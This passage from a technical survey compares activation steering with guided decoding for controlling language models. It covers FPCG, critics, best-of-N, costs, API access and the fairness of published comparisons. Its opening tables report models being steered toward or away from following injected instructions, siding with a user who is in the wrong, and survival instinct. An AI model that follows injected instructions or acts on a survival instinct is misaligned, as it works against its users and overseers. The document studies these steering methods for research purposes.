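| Following injected instructions | 28 / 62 / 82% | 73 / 79 / 88% | 58 / 85 / 94% | 78 / 86 / 93% |
| Siding with a user who is in the wrong | 14 / 70 / 94% | 33 / 70 / 88% | 43 / 59 / 87% | 40 / 66 / 88% |

All 48 changes went in the intended direction, though the smallest, such as the drop from 8% to 6%, could be due to chance. The size of the effect varied a lot, for example on injected instructions, which are extra commands hidden in the data that the model is supposed to process. FPCG more than halved the share of these that the DeepSeek model followed, but it hardly helped Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B resist them. A likely reason is that nearly all the sentences these two models propose lead to the same outcome,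 so the probe has little to choose from.

Kortukov and colleagues excluded malformed answers, from which they could not extract a choice. These made up at most 3% of answers in 45 of the 48 settings. The exceptions were DeepSeek on siding with the user (8% when steered against it, 15% when steered toward it) and gpt-oss-20b steered toward wealth (18%). The probe predicts only the behaviour, so the selection rule does not favour sentences that lead to a properly formatted answer.

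### Comparison with difference-in-means steering

Kortukov and colleagues used the same responses to compute a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour, averaging over all tokens of the final answers. They scaled the vector to the length of the average hidden state, multiplied it by values from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and added it at every generated token. To compare the two methods, they used the strongest steering that added less than 10% malformed answers.

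With that limit, FPCG had a stronger effect on the DeepSeek model than activation steering did for immediate rewards, survival instinct and injected instructions. The two methods were about equal on wealth seeking, and activation steering was slightly stronger on harmful requests and siding with the user.

The larger difference was in perplexity. Activation steering raised it in nine of the twelve settings (six behaviours, each in two directions), while FPCG raised it in one.

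Results on the other models were mixed:

- On Qwen3-14B, FPCG did better on every behaviour except survival instinct, where its effect was weaker.
- On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three of the six behaviours. For the other three (harmful requests, injected instructions and wealth seeking) it ruined almost all the answers, while FPCG still worked.
- On QwQ-32B, activation steering was typically stronger, but it failed on survival instinct, where FPCG worked.

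#### How fair the comparison is

The limit on malformed answers applied only to activation steering. FPCG would have exceeded it in two settings, including the one in which the DeepSeek model sided with the user 94% of the time. The paper's statement that FPCG steered gpt-oss-20b toward wealth without any loss of quality also conflicts with its results, since 18% of the answers in that setting were malformed.

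The steering vectors may have been less effective than they could have been. They were computed from answers alone, which worked worst in the tests by Ye and colleagues. The strength settings were also coarse, and even the weakest added a vector half as long as the average hidden state. A smaller vector might have changed the behaviour with less damage.

FPCG has low perplexity partly because the model writes every candidate sentence in its ordinary way. Low perplexity shows that the sentences remain natural, but they can still contain false statements or bad arguments. The comparison did not measure whether either method harmed the model's accuracy on other tasks. It also left out prompting, which beat steering vectors in *AxBench* and might be enough to make a model prefer immediate rewards.

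#### Better features or a better way to use them

FPCG differs from difference-in-means steering in two ways. It uses prediction features instead of detection features, and it selects text instead of changing hidden states. The experiments covered only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Add a direction to hidden states | Choose between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Detection features | Difference-in-means steering | Not tested |
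| Prediction features | Not tested | FPCG |

The results do not establish the paper's claim that prediction features are a better target for steering, because choosing between natural sentences may preserve quality whatever features the probe uses.

Jung and colleagues tested the missing combination in the lower left, though for a different task. They took the direction their probe used to predict social events (changes in relationships or social structure) and added it to the model's hidden states while it wrote a story. With OLMo-3.1-32B, fairly strong steering toward social events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away from them lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength increased these changes to 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories steered toward social events no longer contained any recognisable event.

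The same approach failed with Gemma-4-31B. Strong steering in either direction reduced social events and often made the text break down, although Gemma's probes had been the most accurate of the four models'. A direction that predicts accurately is therefore not always good for steering. In *ChainSearch* (2026), probes predicted whether the final answer to a synthetic search task would be right, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The paper likewise cautions that a probe's direction may not be the best one for steering.

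FPCG avoids this problem because it uses the probe only to rank prefixes, so the direction does not need to have any causal effect. Every candidate is text that the model might have written anyway, much like the probe's training data, whereas RE-Control's critic has to score edited states that were not in its training data. However, FPCG's advantage weakens over a long response, because repeatedly choosing the most extreme of ten sentences can produce a text that the model would rarely write.

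### An earlier method: similarity to a goal

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), Nath, Slack and colleagues had already used hidden states to score unfinished text. They read the states of a reward model, not the model writing the text, and trained the reward model so that its states would indicate where an answer was heading.

The training data are pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Besides the usual loss for ranking the two, training raises

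log σ( cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) ) + log( 1 − σ( cos(hₘ, hₙ) ) )

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The first term makes hᵢ and hⱼ, the states at an earlier and a later token of the preferred answer, more similar. The second term makes hₘ, also from the preferred answer, less similar to hₙ, which comes from the rejected one. Over many pairs, the state in the middle of a good answer comes to resemble the states that good answers reach later. Kortukov and colleagues found that a detector of finished behaviour works badly earlier in the text, and this training is meant to produce one representation that works both for finished behaviour and earlier in the text.

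To score a prefix, Nath and colleagues compute a goal state, usually the average final state of many preferred answers, and measure the prefix's similarity to it:

Q = cos(h, h_goal)

They first used Q to filter solutions to math problems. They started with 50 solutions per problem, discarded any in which Q fell below zero at some token, and took a majority vote over the rest.

| Test | Plain vote | Vote after filtering | Solutions discarded | Tokens saved |
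|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.8% | 86.0% | 36% | 26% |
| MATH | 55.6% | 59.6% | 66% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the model stops writing as soon as Q turns negative, as DeepConf does when confidence drops, but the experiment used solutions that already existed.

Goal states built from the last token of each good solution worked better than those built from wrong solutions or from a random token of each good solution. Using random tokens lowered accuracy on MATH from 59.6% to 57.3%.

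Nath and colleagues then used the similarity in self-evaluation guided beam search, where it replaced the model's grade C for each step. The goal state was the average of only 20 answers that people had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. The search used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and drew two samples at a time. GPT-4 compared the results with answers from a model fine-tuned on the same examples, which ran the search with its own scores. It preferred the similarity-guided answers in 54.8% of comparisons for helpfulness, 56.1% for correctness, 58.3% for coherence and 60.8% for complexity.

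The paper describes the first result as a 9.6% improvement in helpfulness, but the difference between 54.8% and 45.2% is 9.6 percentage points. The two systems used different models and different scores, so without a test of the original Llama model guided by its own grades, we cannot tell how much the similarity score contributed.

Once the reward model exists, a developer can define a new goal state with a few good examples, instead of the thousands of completions FPCG needs for its labels. But similarity to the goal state is not an estimate of a probability, and an average of good answers is a vague goal. The researchers left out verbosity because they worried that averaging would lose the information needed to recognise it.

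### The cost of sampling candidates

With ten candidates per sentence, FPCG generates roughly ten times as much text as it keeps. This generation takes up most of the computation, since the probe that scores the candidates adds almost none. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored complete answers with linear layers on hidden states and outperformed text-based reward models while using less than 0.005% of their parameters.

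On one A100 graphics processor, a test run of 1,000 answers with the DeepSeek model took 2 to 32 hours with FPCG and 2 to 20 hours with activation steering, depending on the behaviour and the setting. The longest FPCG run averaged almost two minutes per answer. The times for the two methods differ by less than a factor of ten, possibly because a graphics processor can generate several candidates at once. Activation steering also needed a separate run for every strength the researchers tried.

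FPCG requires more preparation than difference-in-means steering, which can use the original responses without resampling. Resampling took 6 to 24 hours per behaviour for the DeepSeek model, and up to 40 hours on four processors for QwQ-32B. Training the probe took minutes at most.

Using fewer candidates saves the most time. Kortukov and colleagues found that more candidates strengthened the effect on average, but that choosing between just two already changed the behaviour considerably. They suggest varying the number during generation, and two earlier methods offer ways to do so. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) generates more candidates for the opening. In its example, four successive blocks get 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates instead of three each, which keeps the total the same. This would suit a model whose first sentence can lower the chance of compliance from 70% to 40%.

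*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) instead adds candidates only where the model is uncertain about the next token, since elsewhere many would be near-duplicates. For FPCG this rule could waste candidates, because the next token can be uncertain due to wording alone when the outcome is already settled.

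## How the methods compare in reach, cost, access and failure

A steering vector and a critic can have almost the same effect on a single next token. Their effects differ more across a whole vocabulary and a whole text, and the methods also differ in what a developer needs before using them.

### One formula for steering and guidance

Adding a vector u to the pre-logit state raises the logit of token i by Wᵢ · u, where Wᵢ is that token's row in the matrix W. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the token's probability gets multiplied by exp(Wᵢ · u). Guided decoding also multiplies probabilities, but its factors come from a score:

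steering vector: P(i) × exp( Wᵢ · u )

critic: P(i) × V(prefix + i) / V(prefix)

reward model: P(i) × exp( w · r(prefix + i) )

The last line is the sampling version of ARGS with reward weight w, as given in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). If the products do not add up to one, dividing each by their total normalizes them.

The three tokens from the CriticControl example show how close the results can be. Suppose a vector shifts their logits by −0.693, 0 and +0.693, which halves the first weight and doubles the last:

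| Token | Probability | Vector's factor | After steering | Critic's factor | After the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.316 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.421 | 2.25 | 0.45 |

If the shift for C were 0.811, the logarithm of 2.25, the two results would be identical. But a vector cannot produce every combination of shifts. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the rows of W for A, B and C are −1, 0 and 1. Setting u to 0.693 gives the shifts above. Every u shifts A and C by equal amounts in opposite directions, so no u can match the critic exactly or make B more likely relative to both A and C.

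Real models have larger hidden states, but still too few dimensions to adjust every token independently. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. At one prefix, a vector can generally match any factors a critic assigns to ten candidates, but it also shifts the probabilities of the other tokens in ways nobody chose.

A fixed pre-logit vector also cannot adapt to the preceding words, because it multiplies each token's weight by the same factor after every prefix, just as a fixed list of logit biases would. A critic for positive hotel reviews, for example, should make "dirty" less likely after "The room was" and more likely after "The room was never", but a fixed vector cannot do both. RE-Control avoids this limitation by computing a new edit from each hidden state. AISP and MISVO avoid it only partly, since their edits vary with the position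 but not with the preceding words.

#### Edits at earlier layers

The formula does not hold for a vector added at an earlier layer, because the remaining layers are not linear. Suppose a later component outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. Adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at 0, while adding 1 to an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 2. The same vector can therefore raise a token's logit after one prefix and not change it after another.

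Adding a vector changes the length of the hidden state as well as its direction. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that large additions collapse the normal structure of the hidden states, and describes rotating the state instead. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding (3, 1) to the state (1, 3) gave (4, 4). Rotating (1, 3) halfway toward the steering direction gives about (2.24, 2.24), which points the same way as (4, 4) but keeps the original length.

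Steering every token with the same strength also causes problems. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts act on the hidden states. The paper's method learns to estimate a separate strength for each token, which improved control. Prompting still did better on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, because complex instructions require more than moving the hidden states along a single direction.

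### Requirements and costs

The table uses the settings of the main experiments. The third column gives the approximate extra work for each token of the final answer.

| Method | What it needs | Extra work per token | What it can change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished answers, a reward model | N tokens written | Which answer the user gets | Wrong answers with high rewards |
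| Self-evaluation beam search | Token probabilities, a grading prompt | Up to 80 tokens written and graded | Which reasoning steps survive | Good grades for plausible mistakes |
| DeepConf | Token probabilities for the whole trace | Up to 512 tokens written | Which traces vote | Confident traces that share a wrong answer |
| CriticControl | Logits, a critic trained on scored texts | Ten critic evaluations | The odds of likely next tokens | Small errors that build up |
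| ARGS | Logits, a ready-made reward model | Ten reward evaluations | The odds of likely next tokens | Over-optimisation, misjudged fragments |
| Step critics | Continuations of any prefix, labelled solutions | 4 to 100 tokens written | Which partial solutions survive | Losing a sound prefix |
| Fixed steering vector | Hidden states, often about 100 pairs of texts | One vector addition | Tone, topic and general behaviour | Invented facts, incoherence, lost accuracy |
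| RE-Control | Pre-logit states, a critic trained on many scored answers | A few gradient steps in a small network | Each next-token distribution | Edits toward states the critic misjudges |
| AISP and MISVO | Pre-logit states, a reward model or tests | 256 to 1,024 tokens written | The answer to one prompt | Drift, over-optimisation |
| FPCG | Hidden states to read, thousands of completions for training | Ten tokens written | Which sentences survive | No effect if all candidates lead to the same outcome |

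Guided decoding can use information that the model lacks. For example, a unit test can reject a faulty program even if nothing in the model's hidden states reveals the fault. A steering vector computed from the model's own states lacks such outside information, and Wehner and colleagues note that these methods cannot control a concept the model never learned to represent. AISP and MISVO are exceptions among steering methods because an outside reward shapes their edits.

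Scores are also easier to combine than vectors. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* merges a reward and a safety penalty into one score that any guided method can use. By contrast, Wehner and colleagues cite several studies in which steering toward more than one concept at once weakened control and did more damage to the model's abilities. They also cite preliminary evidence that vectors computed from short answers steer long ones poorly.

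#### What a vector costs in practice

Adding a vector slows generation slightly. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using vectors of zeros so that the text stayed the same. With many prompts at once and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, editing all 28 layers lowered the output from 7,563 to 7,074 tokens per second, a loss of 6.5%. The loss was 12% for short answers and 16% for a single prompt with a long answer. A larger model would probably lose a smaller share, because its ordinary computation takes longer.

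Preparation can also be quick. *AUSteer*, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), took about 15 minutes to compute its steering signals from contrasting texts and needed no more memory than ordinary generation.

Choosing the strength usually takes longer. Developers normally search for it by generating complete answers at many settings, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points out. Trying ten strengths at each of five layers on 100 prompts means generating 5,000 answers. The paper proposes shortening the search by predicting whether an edit will succeed before the model finishes its answer.

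### Access to commercial and open models

Users of commercial models can see very little of what most of these methods need. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an interface that can return the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position and add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Support varies by model, especially among reasoning models. In mid-2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed token probabilities and logit biases as unsupported for all the reasoning models.

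DeepConf needs 20 probabilities per position throughout the reasoning, but OpenAI's interface returns them only for the tokens of the visible message. To use a word-level critic, a user would have to send a new request for each token, because the critic's factors change with every token while the biases in a request stay fixed.

Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models offers even less. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores requests for token probabilities and logit biases, returns only one answer per request and leaves out the model's reasoning. Newer Claude models also reject any temperature below 1.

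Stepwise search has to continue from a chosen prefix, and this has also become harder. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept a partly written answer to continue, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno. A user can paste the partial solution into a new prompt instead, but the model may then comment on it or start again, and a critic trained on ordinary continuations may misjudge the result.

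Best-of-N and majority voting still work, because a user can send the same prompt many times and compare the finished answers. A user can also ask a model to grade text in words, but these grades are less fine-grained than scores based on token probabilities. Neither company's documentation for these interfaces lists any way to read or change hidden states, so only the companies themselves can use steering.

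#### Software for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can in principle use every method in the table, but the software for running models efficiently has been an obstacle. vLLM, one of the most popular of these programs, serves many users at once. Its standard version does not let users read or change important internal states, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *vLLM Hook v1*.

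Ko and colleagues' plug-in has two modes. The read-only mode records selected hidden states without affecting the text, which suits a probe like FPCG's. The other mode adds steering vectors, with settings that can differ between requests. Ko and colleagues report that either mode slows generation only slightly by default, but warn that recording or editing many states can take much more time and memory.

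*EasySteer* also adds steering to vLLM. The tools are less mature for very large models, which developers have to split across several processors. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source steering libraries did not yet support splitting models this way.

### A count of published comparisons

In their 2025 survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner and colleagues counted how often methods that edit representations had beaten the alternatives. Seven papers included a comparison with decoding-based methods, and the representation method controlled the behaviour better in five and worse in two. Three papers also compared the damage to general abilities, and the representation method did less damage in all three.

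This is weak evidence that steering works better. If the two kinds of method were equally good and each paper's result were a coin flip, steering would still have a 23% chance of winning in at least five of the seven papers. Counting wins also leaves out their size and gives careful and careless studies the same weight.

A bigger problem, Wehner and colleagues warn, is that most of the comparisons come from papers that propose a representation method. Researchers usually tune their own method carefully but may run a rival at its default settings. They also choose the tasks and are less likely to publish a new method that loses. Papers that propose guided-decoding methods have the opposite bias, but a survey of representation methods would include few of them.

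The survey's comparisons with prompting suggest how much this could matter. Representation methods beat prompting in 18 papers and did worse in 7. Yet prompting clearly won in *AxBench*, even though its researchers had their own representation method to promote.

It is also unclear how far the count applies to critics and search, because the survey describes decoding-based methods mainly as ways of shifting token probabilities, such as contrasting the predictions of two models. Beating contrastive decoding is weak evidence that a method would also beat best-of-N or a step critic.

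### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison should give both methods the same amount of computation, including what is used for tuning. Having each method generate the same number of answers doesn't ensure this, as MISVO's longer running time showed. Running times can also mislead, because they depend on the software. In tests by Xu, Mei and colleagues, *EasySteer* ran the same kind of edit 10.8 times as fast as one older library and 22.3 times as fast as another. Comparing steering in the slowest library with best-of-N in vLLM would therefore mostly measure the difference in speed between the libraries.

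The judge should be independent of the score that guided the text. In guided decoding, for example, the gains from *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) held up when outside reward models did the scoring. In a separate test without a reward model, the method beat greedy decoding from a DPO-trained model in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion.

Even with an independent judge, evaluators must choose whether to compare methods by average reward or by win rate, the share of direct comparisons a method wins. Suppose a method improves one answer in ten by 10 points and makes the other nine worse by half a point. Its average reward rises by 0.55, but it loses 90% of direct comparisons. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that the choice of measure can change which method looks best in theory.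 Earlier analyses used average true reward and found best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block used win rate instead and proved that previously proposed alternatives were suboptimal. Best-of-N remained open to over-optimisation under either measure.

Comparisons should include a well-written prompt as a baseline and report how much control reduces text quality. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did both in a small test of steering. On Gemma-2-9B, CAA raised the share of positive texts from 59% to 73% without lowering the fluency score. An automatically written prompt raised the share to 67% but lowered the fluency score from 4.9 to 4.0.

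However, the model names suggest that the models were not instruction-tuned, which would put prompting at a disadvantage. The fluency score counts word patterns, so it would miss an invented fact. *EasyEdit2* has a place for decoding-based methods but did not yet include any, so the test could not compare them with steering.

#### How close the 2026 studies come

The 2026 comparisons that come closest to meeting these conditions each miss at least one. Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO but did not give the methods equal running time, use a separate judge for preference data or include a prompting baseline. The FPCG study also had no prompting baseline and did not give the methods equal compute.

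*Steer Like the LLM* handles prompting and quality better. It compares steering with prompting on AxBench and on adopting personas, and also measures performance when only coherent answers count. Its own method did better than existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on both tasks. This is a clear advance on the original AxBench results, but it doesn't show how steering compares with a critic.

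A convincing test would give each method the same processor time on the same model and tune them all on the same validation prompts. People or a separate judge would then compare the answers, and the test would also measure accuracy on unrelated tasks. Unit tests or checkable answers would be better than these judgments, as long as the guide had no access to the tests used for the final score.

### Using both together

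A developer can combine the approaches. Wehner and colleagues found four papers that combined a representation method with prompting, fine-tuning or a decoding-based method, and in all four the combination controlled the model better than either part alone. But researchers typically tried combinations when their own method had failed to beat the baseline, and four papers are too few to show when combining helps.

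There is good reason to expect some benefit from combining the methods, because search can choose only from text the model proposes, and steering can make suitable text more common. If a suitable answer appears once in 1,000 samples, best-of-64 has a 6% chance of drawing one. If steering raises the rate to one in 50, the chance rises to 73%. The scorer can also discard samples that steering has made incoherent, if it detects the damage.

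MISVO both edits the hidden states and returns the best answer from the whole search. With the smallest model that Entesari and colleagues tested, the average reward per round rose as the search went on. The edits therefore improved the proposals themselves, so selection does not account for the whole gain.

Combining selection with steering by a fixed vector takes hardly any more time than selection alone. At the 6.5% loss of speed measured for long answers, a developer could generate about 15 steered answers in the time of 16 ordinary ones. Comparing the best of 15 steered answers with the best of 16 ordinary ones would therefore be a nearly fair test of whether steering adds anything, and would take little compute.

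Token-level combinations need more care because the two methods' factors multiply. In the three-token example, the vector alone raises C from 20% to 42%, and the critic alone raises it to 45%. Applying both at full strength raises it to 68%. Taking the square root of every factor, which halves the strength of each method, lowers C to 44%.

The critic's values also estimate what will happen if the unmodified model finishes the text. If a vector has already made the model polite, the critic will still penalise words that would have led the original model to be rude, and the combination will overcorrect. Steering also changes the input to a critic that reads hidden states. Training the critic on texts and states from the steered model would address both problems, but the developer would have to repeat the training whenever the vector or its strength changed.
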